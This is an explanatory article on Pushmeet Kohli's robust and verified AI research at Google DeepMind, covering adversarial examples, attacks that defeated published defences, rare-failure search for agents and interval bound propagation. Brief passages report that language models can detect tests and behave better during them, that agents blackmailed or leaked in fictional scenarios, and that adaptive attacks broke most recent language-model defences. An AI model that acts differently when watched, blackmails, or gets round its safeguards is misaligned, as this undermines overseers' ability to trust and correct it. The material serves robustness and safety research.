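# Pushmeet Kohli on robust and verified AI at Google DeepMind

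## Kohli's programme and his view of reliable AI

Pushmeet Kohli is a computer scientist at Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory. He joined in 2017 and founded its robust machine learning team, which tries to build systems that keep working on unusual or hostile inputs and, where possible, to prove mathematically that they will. He is now better known for running the laboratory's scientific work, which includes AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The robustness research is part of a wider effort to develop testing and proof methods for neural networks, similar to those engineers have long used on ordinary software.

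Kohli grew up in Dehradun, in northern India. As an undergraduate he interned at Microsoft Research with a group in formal methods, the study of how to prove that a program does what it should, and he then wrote a doctoral thesis on optimization for computer vision. According to TIME's 2023 profile, he spent nearly eleven years at Microsoft, where he ended as director of research in its Cognition group. The team he set up at DeepMind has had several names. TIME calls it Safe and Reliable AI, later Responsible and Reliable AI, while the group called itself Robust and Verified Deep Learning in 2019, and a 2021 talk abstract from Los Alamos National Laboratory uses "Robust and Verified AI team". By June 2019 he also led DeepMind's science programme, as he explained in a podcast interview, *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind’s plan to make AI systems robust & reliable*, by Wiblin and Harris (2019). A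 mid-2026 biography, Google Research's *Pushmeet Kohli*, lists him as Chief Scientist of Google Cloud, vice president of research at Google DeepMind, and founder and head of its AI for Science and Strategic Initiatives Unit. Google changed the leadership of Google DeepMind on 5 August 2026. Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai and DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis did not mention Kohli in their messages to staff, published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026), but this is only weak evidence that his posts stayed the same.

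### Average case, worst case and a sloth

Developers usually train a machine learning system on one set of examples and count its mistakes on another, which measures its average performance on typical inputs. A system with an excellent average can still perform very badly in the worst case, which is the most damaging input within some allowed range.

In *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) illustrated the gap with a photograph of a three-toed sloth. An image classifier recognised the animal with more than 99% confidence. When they added a small, carefully calculated pattern of noise, the same classifier labelled the picture a race car, again with more than 99% confidence. No pixel had changed by more than 0.0078, on a scale where 1 is full brightness. That is about two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, too little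 for a person to notice. Researchers use the term "adversarial example" for an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong.

The classifier violated a specification, which is a precise statement of a property that a system's outputs must have for every input in a stated set. In this case, the classifier must answer "sloth" for every image x′ in which no pixel differs from the original photograph x by more than ε, the perturbation radius. Ordinary test accuracy is little evidence that the classifier meets this specification, because a test set contains x and almost none of these altered images. Testing them all is also infeasible. A handwritten digit in the small MNIST collection, a standard practice set, has 784 pixels, and if each may only brighten a step, darken a step or stay the same, there are already about 10^374 variants.

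### The post of March 2019

The sloth appeared in a DeepMind post of 28 March 2019 by Kohli, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, Jonathan Uesato and Sven Gowal. Readers first saw the post under the title *Towards Robust and Verified AI*, which a press report used that week. That report survives as MacSurfer's *Google’s DeepMind asks what it means for AI to fail*. DeepMind's site uses the title about bugs.

The authors took their central definition from programming, where a bug is any behaviour that breaks the specification. A mistake that occurs once in a billion inputs is still a bug if the specification covers that input. A system with no specification has no bugs, however badly it behaves, so it is important to write the right specification. The specifications the authors had in mind included tolerance of small input changes, safety constraints that exclude catastrophic failures, and predictions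 that obey the laws of physics.

They set the field three tasks. The first is testing, which means searching for inputs that break the specification, where ordinary evaluation only samples typical ones. The second is training networks to fit the specification as well as the data. The third is proving that no allowed input breaks the specification. A search may find no violations only because it is weak, and they pointed to image classifiers that looked robust until stronger attacks cut their accuracy to roughly zero. Their proof method, by contrast, never certified a false property but could fail to certify a true one. When the attack and the proof both fail for an input, nobody knows whether the specification holds there.

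The post ended with four hopes for the years ahead:

- AI itself would help to design the tests and proofs, since people would find it harder and harder to fit them to larger systems by hand.
- Engineers would get public, partly standardised tools that expose a system's failures before it does widespread harm.
- Research on adversarial examples would move beyond small changes to images, towards properties that matter directly in the real world.
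- Systems would learn specifications, starting from partial human statements and improving on them through feedback.

The hope for learned specifications is the biggest concession, because it implies that people often cannot say exactly what correct behaviour is. DeepMind's safety researchers had already distinguished three kinds of specification. The ideal specification is what the designers want, the design specification is the objective they actually optimise, and the revealed specification is how the system behaves. A proof can show that the system's behaviour meets the design specification, but no verifier can establish that the design specification matches the ideal one.

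### Kohli's case in the 80,000 Hours interview

Two months after the post, Kohli explained the thinking behind it to Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice on pressing global problems. Wiblin described the common view that some researchers make AI more powerful and others fix the problems this creates. Kohli replied that he does not see safety work as a tax, as many people do. He compared it to a seatbelt, which hardly matters over a single kilometre but makes a driver much more likely to finish a drive around the planet.

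The argument is strong because risk accumulates. If each kilometre carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a crash that ends the trip, the chance of at least one such crash over 40,000 kilometres, about the circumference of the Earth, is about 33%. A belt that made half of those crashes survivable would cut the chance of a trip-ending crash to about 18%, so anyone who intends to drive that far should want the belt for selfish reasons. The argument is weaker for a company that cares mostly about the first few kilometres, or whose crashes injure other people. Kohli himself partly conceded the point when Wiblin asked whether certain capability research should wait for safety work. He said it depends on the context, because a safety-critical deployment requires an understanding of how the system behaves, while a proof of concept does not.

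Wiblin, not Kohli, introduced the comparison with bridges in the interview. He recalled hearing from someone else that nobody hires one group to build a bridge and another to stop it falling down, because a bridge that falls down is not a bridge. Kohli answered "Yeah, absolutely."

Kohli described machine learning as a translation service. A developer brings a specification, usually in the form of examples, and gets back a system that is supposed to satisfy it. The examples are only a partial specification, so the hard question is whether the system does what its developer meant on inputs the developer never listed. Researchers call this generalization and have studied it since the field began. On this view, robustness is the same question asked about harder inputs, and Kohli concluded that robustness and machine learning in general are one problem, which every practitioner should be working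 on. When Wiblin asked, he also agreed with the separate and bolder claim that work on capabilities generally makes systems safer along the way.

Kohli took from the history of software the lesson that developers cannot leave a bug in place in the hope that nobody will find it, because "Nature will find your bug or the adversary will find your bug". If a program has enough users, one of them will hit the bug by accident, and an attacker will search for it if enough is at stake. He was also encouraged by the progress made on checking whether programs eventually stop. No program can decide this for every other program, but engineers now have good tools that decide it for many real ones. He thought neural networks might even be easier to analyse than conventional code in one respect, since they repeat a few simple operations many times, while conventional code mixes many kinds.

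Kohli was just as wary of test scores. A model that does very well on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has not necessarily solved image recognition. He gave the example of transcription software, which may already be fast and quite accurate, but nobody would rely on it at the United Nations if one wrong word could start a war. How well a system must perform depends on its use, which a benchmark doesn't specify.

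DeepMind also had a team on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that could in principle handle any problem. Kohli called it a sister team to his own, which worked on systems already in use. He thought the two teams shared their basic problems, except in specifying what a system should do. The developer of a narrow product can do this in a limited vocabulary, but it is unclear what vocabulary would work for a machine that can do anything.

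When Wiblin asked whether anyone would manage to formally verify the systems that people want to use, Kohli answered that "you can only verify what you can specify". He regarded proof as a hard search problem of a kind that researchers have solved before, and he worried more about specification. The description of a car as a thing with four wheels that moves, for example, also fits a child's four-wheeled scooter. People quickly clear up such misunderstandings because they share concepts, but he did not think anyone could assume that a machine shares them.

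### Does safety come with capability?

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested something close to Kohli's bolder claim. The title is their term for presenting capability gains as safety progress. They ran a set of language models through a dozen capability benchmarks and extracted the single factor that best explained the differences between models, which accounted for about 71% of the variation among the 26 chat models. Each model's position on that factor became its capability score. For image classifiers, they used ImageNet accuracy instead. They then checked whether safety benchmarks, all scored so that higher meant safer, ranked the models in the same order as capability did. A correlation of 100% means an identical order and −100% a reversed one.

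| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Classifies natural photographs that fool other models | 97.9% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common human misconceptions | 81.2% |
| GCG | Resists computer-generated text that unlocks harmful answers | −28.4% |
| PGD on ImageNet | Resists worst-case changes to pixels | −41.8% |
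| Sycophancy | Does not echo the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely, but the robustness benchmarks split in a way that matters for Kohli's position. As models improve, they get better at classifying photographs that are hard by accident, almost in lockstep, but not at resisting pixel changes computed by an attacker. In Kohli's terms, capability helps much more against nature than against an adversary, and his team had put much of its effort into the adversarial problem. The −41.8% correlation between capability and adversarial robustness needs some care, since it comes from 63 classifiers that had all been trained against attacks, and a trade-off between accuracy and resistance among them may partly explain it. It is still far from the 97.9% correlation for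 naturally hard photographs.

Ren and colleagues also collected verbal arguments about whether robustness is separate from capability. One is that it is separate, because people who resist poison well are not more intelligent for it. Another is that robustness is itself a capability, since self-driving cars are rare because they are not robust enough. This second argument is close to Kohli's. Ren and colleagues called both dubious and wanted to settle the question with measurements. They advised safety researchers not to work on problems that larger models will fix anyway.

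There is a more basic reason to distinguish safety from capability. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) compares two of OpenAI's language models. GPT-5 beats GPT-2 at nearly everything, but it may be judged less safe because it could help design a weapon and GPT-2 could not. Kohli's framework can cover this with one more specification, "do not help design weapons". Somebody has to add that specification, because it does not follow from doing the task well, and in this case doing the task well creates the danger.

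Findings from 2026 are more mixed. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined models from 2024 and 2025 that act as agents, using tools to carry out tasks. Models with more general knowledge did better on customer-service tasks (a correlation of +0.60) and worse at refraining from blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44 across 21 models). These samples are small, and they found that another correlation, −0.64 with seven models, disappeared with 18. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how such agents fail, reports that safety training reduced their vulnerability by more than general scaling would predict, as one would expect if safety needs work of its own.

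Later research strongly supports Kohli's warning about benchmarks, and it may be a mistake to treat "safety" as one quantity. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared 56 benchmarks on 53 models and found that safety benchmarks with the same stated subject often rank models quite differently. The accuracy score of BBQ, a popular test of social bias, agreed more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias, yet it is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model. Ren and colleagues had already criticised Google DeepMind, Kohli's employer, for reporting a version of BBQ as a safety metric.

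Kohli's claim that robustness belongs inside machine learning still holds as a statement about how engineers should work. But capability research improves only some safety properties. Resistance to deliberate attack is among those it does not improve, and a laboratory that relied on capability research for safety would underfund work on these properties.

### How much can anyone specify?

The sloth specification works because it compares one picture with its near neighbours and never has to define a sloth. A rule that a car's camera must detect every pedestrian would need a mathematical definition of a pedestrian, and nobody has one. Engineers in formal verification often get around this by writing the specification for the whole vehicle, which must keep a minimum distance from every object, however the camera software classifies it. They then need a mathematical model of the road and the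 other drivers, which is also a serious problem.

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others took this approach close to its limit in a proposal called guaranteed safe AI. Developers would write a mathematical model of how a system's actions affect the world and specify which effects are acceptable. A verifier would then have to provide a checkable proof that the system meets the specification, or at least a bound on the probability that it does not. Critics, including Andrew Dickson, object that such a proof covers only the model, not the world. Proving that a new molecule is harmless would require a far more exact model of the human body than biologists have. The objection seems right for a general-purpose assistant but much less forceful for something like an electricity grid, which engineers can already model well. Kohli drew roughly the same line in 2019 between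 narrow products and general intelligence.

Companies that build general assistants have instead described the behaviour they want in ordinary English. OpenAI revised its Model Spec several times in 2025, and Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Both are long documents that contain a few absolute prohibitions and guidance on whose instructions take priority, but leave much to the model's judgement. Neither is a specification in the strict sense, because no program can decide for every possible answer whether it was honest. Developers can train a model to follow such a document and test whether it does, but they cannot prove that it complies. Still, the approach resembles something Kohli wanted. He told Wiblin that showing a machine examples is a very poor form of teaching, and that people explain tasks to one another in human language and human concepts.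 He also asked whether the machine really shares those concepts, which remains an open question for both documents.

It is unclear from Kohli's later statements whether he has changed his mind. In 2023 he told TIME that his team dealt with safety problems from deploying models in the near term, which matches how he had described its work four years earlier. He called himself cautiously optimistic and expected AI to solve more problems than it creates. He did not return there to specification, or to the idea that robustness and machine learning are one problem. There is clearer evidence that his job has changed, since neither Google Research's biography nor the shorter one on Google's blog, *Pushmeet Kohli*, mentions the robustness team.

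## How to search for rare and worst-case failures

Kohli's team was working on testing, the first of its three tasks, before its 2019 post. Researchers had by then proposed many defences against adversarial examples, and most looked good against the attacks their inventors had tried. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018), which Kohli co-authored, re-examined five of them. When the attack was suited to the defence, accuracy fell to 10% or less for four of the five.

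### What an attack measures

Uesato and colleagues wanted to know a classifier's adversarial risk. For each test image x with correct label y, this takes the altered image x′ within the perturbation radius ε on which the model does worst, and averages the loss over all images:

L = average over (x, y) of [ maximum over x′ within ε of x of loss(x′, y) ]

If a wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer costs 0, L is the share of images that some allowed change would turn into a mistake. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so researchers run an attack f, which returns a single altered image f(x), and measure a surrogate:

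L̂ = average over (x, y) of loss(f(x), y)

Every failure an attack finds is real, but it may miss others, so the measured loss, L̂, is never larger than the true worst-case loss, L. Uesato and colleagues called the gap, L − L̂, the model's obscurity to that attack. Suppose an attack fools the model on 25 of 100 images, while a perfect search would find ways to fool it on 95. The reported adversarial accuracy is then 75%, the true figure is 5%, and the obscurity is 70 percentage points. A larger test set doesn't close the gap, because the error comes from the attack.

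### How a defence hides its failures

Most attacks follow the gradient, which measures how a tiny change in each pixel's brightness affects the classifier's score for the right answer. The attack repeatedly moves every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers this score, staying within the allowed range. This fails if the gradient is useless. For example, a defence that rounds off pixel values turns the score into a staircase, where the slope on each step is zero even though the stairs lead down. The rounding may leave all the damaging images in place and only stop this kind of attack from finding them, which researchers call gradient masking.

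Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which James Spall published in 1992, needs no gradient. The attacker randomly brightens or darkens each pixel, with equal odds, by a small fixed amount, then scores both the resulting image and one with all the changes reversed. The difference between the two scores shows whether that pattern helps or hurts. Averaging over many patterns approximates the slope across a distance wide enough to reach past a flat step in the score. The attacker takes a step in that direction, brings any pixel outside the allowed radius back within it, and repeats the process. SPSA is orders of magnitude less efficient than a gradient attack, so it is mainly useful when gradients fail or for checking whether they have failed.

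The five tests used ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The radius below is in brightness steps out of 255.

| Defence | Images and radius | Accuracy under the original kind of attack | Stronger attack | Accuracy under it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8 | 75% | SPSA | under 10% |
| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2 | 75% | Gradient through the whole system | 0% |
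| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2 | 36% | Gradient averaged over the randomness | under 1% |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2 | 15% | SPSA | 0% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8 | 47% | SPSA | no real change |

PixelDefend makes each image look more like an ordinary photograph before classifying it. It does this through a long chain of small steps that makes the gradient vanish, but the SPSA attack still works because it uses only the final output. Under this attack, the defended model did no better than random guessing, which would score about 10% with ten classes.

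The guided denoiser had won a competition against more than 100 attacks whose designers did not know which defence they faced. Its inventors' hardest test used images computed to fool the classifier without the denoiser. The denoiser's gradient was not hidden, so Uesato and colleagues could treat denoiser and classifier as one network, follow the gradient through both, and reduce accuracy to zero. They also defeated a detector that flags improbable-looking images. It caught 99.7% of ordinary adversarial examples but none that were also optimised to look probable.

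Adversarial training, which trains a network on the damaging images, was the exception. SPSA alone reduced the network's accuracy to 51%, while the gradient attack reduced it to 47%. Only 0.2% of images fooled the network under SPSA but not under the gradient attack. This is decent evidence that 47% was close to the network's true worst-case accuracy, though Uesato and colleagues called it far from conclusive.

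Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner reached similar conclusions at about the same time with different attacks. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) then turned the lesson into advice in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They said that anyone who proposes a defence should assume an attacker who knows exactly how it works, and should build attacks against that particular defence. Standard attacks with standard settings are not enough, since their designers tuned them on earlier defences. They conceded that limits on pixel changes match real threats poorly, but defended testing within these limits because a system that fails even under such small changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones.

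### Why random testing misses rare failures

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), with Kohli also a co-author, extended the problem to agents, which are systems that choose a series of actions and learn from rewards. One agent controlled a simulated human body with 21 joint movements and had to stay standing from a random starting pose. Another drove a simulated car around random tracks. A fall or a collision with a wall counted as a catastrophic failure. With images, the search could make any small change to the pixels, but here it could use only starting conditions that the agent might encounter anyway.

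A typical trained humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes, where an episode is one run from start to finish. The chance of seeing no fall in N episodes is (1 − 1/110,000)^N, so a tester would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall. That is more than the 300,000 episodes developers had used to train the agent. A tester who stopped after 10,000 episodes would have a 91% chance of seeing no falls. As systems become more reliable, random testing becomes even less likely to find their failures. Carlini and colleagues pointed out that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion.

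Testers can train a second network to predict which starting conditions are dangerous, but an agent that almost never fails provides too few failures for the network to learn from. Uesato and colleagues therefore used records from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker and failed often. Each record contained the starting condition, the stage of training, the amount of randomness in the agent's actions, and whether the agent failed. The second network learned from these records to estimate the chance of failure from any starting condition. To look for a failure, the tester draws a batch of ordinary starting conditions, runs the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats with a new batch until the agent fails.

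In the median case, the search needed 198 times fewer episodes than random testing to find a failure for the car and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. It found a humanoid failure after about 33 episodes. The gain in time was smaller. Random testing took 77 hours on average to find a fall, while the search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

They also tried the much simpler method of rerunning the starts that had caused failures during training. It often beat random testing, but it never found a failure for one of the five humanoid agents, because that agent had learned to handle those starts, though it still fell from others. Any fixed collection of past failures has this weakness when used to test a system that has trained on them.

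The method assumes that weaker versions of an agent fail in ways related to how the final one fails. The predictor only has to rank starting conditions by risk, not get the overall failure rate right. But if the final agent has a new kind of failure, such as one caused by a skill the weaker versions lacked, a tester relying on the predictor will search the wrong starting conditions. The assumption held well for falling and crashing, but it is much less safe for a system whose abilities change sharply during training.

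### Estimating how often an agent fails

One failure proves that an agent can fail, but someone deciding whether to deploy it also needs to know how often it will. Testing only from dangerous starting conditions would badly exaggerate the failure rate, so Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling, a standard statistical technique, to correct for the choice of starting conditions.

An agent might fail once in a million runs from 99% of its starting states and once in a hundred from the other 1%. Its overall failure rate would be 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 1 in 9,900. In 10,000 random episodes, a tester would expect about one failure, but would often see none or two.

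The best sampling rule picks each start in proportion to its ordinary probability times the square root of its failure risk. Easy starts get a weight of 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099 and hard ones 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, so the tester draws hard starts about half the time and sees about 50 failures in 10,000 episodes instead of one. Hard starts now come up about 50 times as often as they ordinarily would, so each failure among them counts as about 1/50 of a failure. The rarer failures among easy starts count about double because those starts are drawn about half as often. On average, the weighted total divided by 10,000 equals the true failure rate, and in this example the tester needs about 1/25 as many episodes for the same precision.

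Sampling in proportion to the failure risk itself, rather than its square root, would concentrate too heavily on hard starts, which would make up 99% of the draws. A failure from an easy start would be very rare but would count about a hundredfold, and these occasional jumps would make the estimate exactly as noisy as random testing.

In the experiments, the method needed 750 driving episodes to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, compared with 11,000 for random testing. For the humanoid, it needed 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000. After a long run of random tests, 36 of 50 versions of the humanoid had never fallen, so the tester had no basis for choosing among them. When the weighted method was used to choose, it picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one picked by random testing.

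A bad predictor does not bias the estimate as long as every possible start has some chance of selection, but it does make the estimate erratic. With few episodes, the estimate will usually be too low, because the tester hardly ever visits the starts that the predictor wrongly rates as safe. As a fallback, Uesato and colleagues suggested also running random tests, and using the estimate from those if they find several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing. It does not protect against the most worrying case, a new kind of failure that is also too rare for random testing to find.

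### Simple mazes that defeat good agents

Ruderman, Everett and colleagues, including Kohli, found stranger failures than the humanoid's rare but familiar falls in *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*. Their agents had to find a goal in a three-dimensional maze that they saw from the inside. On average, they did this about as well as people. The researchers then searched for wall layouts that lowered the agents' expected reward, using a method that, like SPSA, needs no gradient.

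Kohli and colleagues found mazes in which the agents almost always failed to reach the goal, and some of these were surprisingly simple. They report that random sampling almost never produced such a maze, and that the agents kept failing after the researchers removed many of the walls, which a person would expect to make the task easier.

The failures also transferred to other agents, including some with a very different network design. This suggests that they came partly from something the agents shared, such as their training mazes, rather than from a quirk of one network. It also supports the assumption behind the failure predictor, at least for agents that learned the same task in similar ways.

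A search like this finds failures but doesn't explain them. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) examines their causes. Its researchers varied one feature of a maze while keeping the rest fixed, and traced failures to causes such as the length of the plan or the discovery of a switch. The three models they tested, which process images and text, solved only 6 of 150 episodes, so failures were easy to find without a sophisticated search.

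### Training on the failures

Adversarial training puts the search inside the training loop. For each batch of images, the developer runs an attack to find damaging versions, then trains the network to give the right answers on them. The result depends heavily on the attack. If the attack takes only one step, the network may learn to mask its gradient, which satisfies the training objective without removing the failures. Attacks with many steps are more reliable, but each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step.

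Kohli's team worked on both problems in a 2019 paper on local linearization, led by Chongli Qin. They added a penalty for any difference between how the loss changes near an image and the straight-line prediction from its gradient. If the loss is close to a straight line, an attack of only a few steps finds nearly the worst case, so the network can't appear robust just because the attack was too weak. The method was considerably faster than ordinary adversarial training and reached 47% adversarial accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 4/255.

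Another 2019 paper from the team, *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, dealt with the shortage of data. A robust classifier must give neighbouring images the same answer, and a developer can train for this without knowing the right answer. Adding unlabelled images to a set of 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images raised adversarial accuracy by about 22 percentage points, more than 95% of the gain from adding the same number of labelled images.

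Sven Gowal and others on the team then tested how much careful engineering could improve adversarial training. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), they varied network size, activation functions, the averaging of weights over training and the use of extra data. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8, they reached 57.2% robust accuracy without extra images and 65.9% with them. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues raised the record to about 74%, using large networks and synthetic images. Ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 is close to 100%, so six years of work on a small benchmark had closed only about half of the gap from 47%. Bartoldson and colleagues projected that robust accuracy would level off near 90% with further scaling. They estimated that people would do no better, because some of the images altered within this radius no longer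 show what their label says, which means the specification itself is slightly wrong.

Even a perfect score would cover only small pixel changes. At the 2019 workshop where Ruderman presented the maze study, Ian Goodfellow, who had helped to introduce adversarial training, urged researchers to look beyond such changes, according to the Future of Life Institute. Gowal, Kohli and others tried this in 2020 with an image generator that represents aspects of a picture separately, such as a person's face and their skin tone or make-up. They searched for combinations that the classifier got wrong even though the correct label stayed the same. Training on these combinations cut the error rate of a smile detector by 21%. The approach comes closer to the variation in real photographs, but it cannot cover variations that the generator cannot produce.

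For agents, the equivalent is to train on the worst environments. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, did this to try to keep agents from learning the wrong goal. For example, an agent whose target always sits in one corner during training may learn to go to the corner instead of the target. Their adversary looks for layouts with the highest regret, the gap between the best possible score and the agent's own. Searching for the lowest score would be less useful because it would favour unsolvable mazes. Training on high-regret layouts made agents more likely to learn the intended goal than training on random ones, though it did not always succeed.

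### Language models in 2025 and 2026

A simulator can detect when a humanoid has fallen, but no program can reliably decide whether any given text is harmful. *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, covers an early attempt to train on failures anyway. Ziegler's group at Redwood Research wanted to stop a story-writing model from describing injuries. They paid people to find injury descriptions that a filter missed, then retrained the filter on them. After retraining, people using the group's search tool took 26 minutes to find a new failure, up from 13. This was a real improvement, but far from the near-perfect reliability the group had hoped for.

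The lesson about weak attacks also applies to language models. In October 2025 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, from several universities and laboratories including Google DeepMind, published *The Attacker Moves Second*, a study of 12 recent defences for these models. In the original tests of most of the defences, almost no attacks succeeded. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. These results closely resemble the 2018 table, which covered a different kind of system. A low attack success rate in a published test is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the testers knew how the defence worked and tried hard to break it.

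If a language model answers 100 million requests a day, a failure that occurs once in a million requests will happen about 100 times a day. In 2025 Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic estimated the probability of a bad answer to each of a modest number of requests. They then measured how the highest probabilities rose with the number of requests, and extrapolated to forecast the worst cases among up to a thousand times as many. Like the failure predictor, this method uses near misses, but they come from the finished model instead of weaker versions.

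Language models can often detect that they are being tested, according to a 2025 paper that *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights May 25* (2025) chose as its paper of the month, and a model that detects a test might behave better in it than in real use. The 2018 work did not face this problem, because a humanoid balancing in a simulator cannot detect that it is being tested. A stronger attack does not necessarily fix the problem, because the attack is itself part of the test.

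Researchers could check a test by deliberately planting a fault in a model. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists creating misaligned models for researchers to try their methods on among its research priorities. If researchers know what is wrong with a model, they can count how often a test misses it, which is about as close as anyone can come to measuring obscurity directly. The results will carry over to other models only if planted faults resemble those that arise naturally, much as the failure predictor works only if weak agents fail like strong ones.

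## How to train a network to a specification and prove it complies

A search that finds no failure may have missed one. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows this with a picture of a handwritten eight in which each pixel could change by up to 0.1 of full brightness. A gradient attack with 200 steps and 10 restarts found no change that fooled the network, but an exhaustive search found one that made it answer "two". Kohli and his co-authors wanted a guarantee that no such image exists, and it had to be quick enough to compute at every training step. They used bounds, which are numbers that an output cannot pass, whichever allowed input the network receives.

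### Passing intervals through a network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) starts from the range each input may take and computes lower and upper limits for every value in the network, one layer at a time. Most networks alternate between linear layers, which multiply their inputs by a table of weights W and add constants b, and ReLUs, which replace negative results with zero.

For the linear layer, it is easiest to describe each range by its centre μ and its radius r, which is half its width:

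new μ = Wμ + b

new r = |W| r

Here |W| is W with the minus signs removed. The signs don't matter for the radius because uncertainty in an input widens the result equally whether the input is added or subtracted. The ReLU never falls as its input rises, so applying it to the old limits gives the new ones, max(0, old lower limit) and max(0, old upper limit).

Take a network with inputs x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.2, each free to vary by ε = 0.1, and two hidden values:

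h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

The specification is that h2 − h1 − 0.05 stays above zero for every allowed input. The centres after the linear layer are 0.4 and 0.8, and both radii are 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. So h1 lies between 0.2 and 0.6, and h2 between 0.6 and 1.0. The ReLUs change nothing because both ranges are positive. IBP's worst case combines the smallest h2 with the largest h1, which gives 0.6 − 0.6 − 0.05 = −0.05. Because this is below zero, IBP cannot prove that the network meets the specification.

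The property is nevertheless true. Since h2 − h1 = 2·x2, and x2 is at least 0.1, the real minimum is 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15. IBP fails to prove this because it combines the lowest value of h2, which requires x1 to be 0.5, with the highest value of h1, which requires x1 to be 0.7, and no single input produces both. Researchers call the method sound but incomplete because it never certifies a false property but can fail to certify a true one.

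Gowal and colleagues removed some of the slack by merging the last linear layer with the specification. Suppose the small network scored the right class as h1 + h2 and the wrong class as 2·h1. Separate limits for the two scores would guarantee only that the right class trails by at most 0.4. Subtracting the wrong class's formula from the right class's before computing limits gives h2 − h1, which is at least 0.

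### Training on the bound

For a classifier, IBP yields a set of worst-case scores: the lower limit for the correct class and the upper limit for each of the others. If the correct class still wins, the proof for that image is complete. The team put these scores into the training objective next to the ordinary ones:

L = κ · loss(ordinary scores) + (1 − κ) · loss(worst-case scores)

The first part rewards fitting the data and the second rewards meeting the specification. The loss on these scores is never lower than the worst loss, so reducing it lowers the limit on how high the worst loss can be. An attack can't provide this guarantee because it may underestimate the worst loss.

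Training on the full specification from the start is unstable because the intervals in an untrained network are very wide. The team began with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training, then slowly lowered κ to 1/2 and raised ε to its target. The target could be larger than the radius used in the final test. For example, they trained at 0.4 to get their best MNIST network for a radius of 0.3.

The table gives verified error, the share of test images for which nobody has proved the network's answer correct under every allowed change. The ImageNet images were reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

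| Images and radius | Best earlier verified error | Verified error with IBP | Ordinary error with IBP | Ordinary error with standard training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 19.32% | 8.05% | 1.66% | 0.65% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.22% | 67.96% | 50.51% | 16.66% |
| Small ImageNet, 1/255 | none | 93.87% | 84.04% | 48.84% |

The MNIST result was a large advance, but the ImageNet result was mainly a proof of concept. The network was provably right on about 6% of ImageNet images, compared with 0.1% for a classifier that always gave the same answer.

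On CIFAR-10, the attack fooled the trained network on 65.23% of images and the proof failed on 67.96%. The true worst-case error lies between those figures, so fewer than 3 images in 100 remained undecided. But the training also reduced ordinary accuracy, and the network got half of the unaltered photographs wrong, about three times as many as a standard one. A likely reason is that large weights widen the intervals, as the formula for the radius shows, so training pushes the weights down, which limits what the network can learn.

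### Why a loose bound trained better than tight ones

Other researchers had developed tighter bounds that took more computation, and earlier results seemed to show that good verified accuracy required them. IBP did better in most of the tests because penalizing wide intervals during training leads to network weights that keep the intervals narrow. To check this, Gowal and colleagues ran an exact solver on each image for up to ten minutes. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the solver only lowered the verified error from 68.44% with IBP alone to 67.96%.

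IBP's speed also helped, because the team could use the time saved for larger networks and more tuning. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with standard training, 3.5 with IBP, 8.5 with adversarial training and two minutes with a tighter method by Eric Wong and colleagues. In 2022 Nikola Jovanović and colleagues added a third explanation, that some tighter bounds jump or swing sharply when the weights change slightly, which makes them hard to improve with gradient training.

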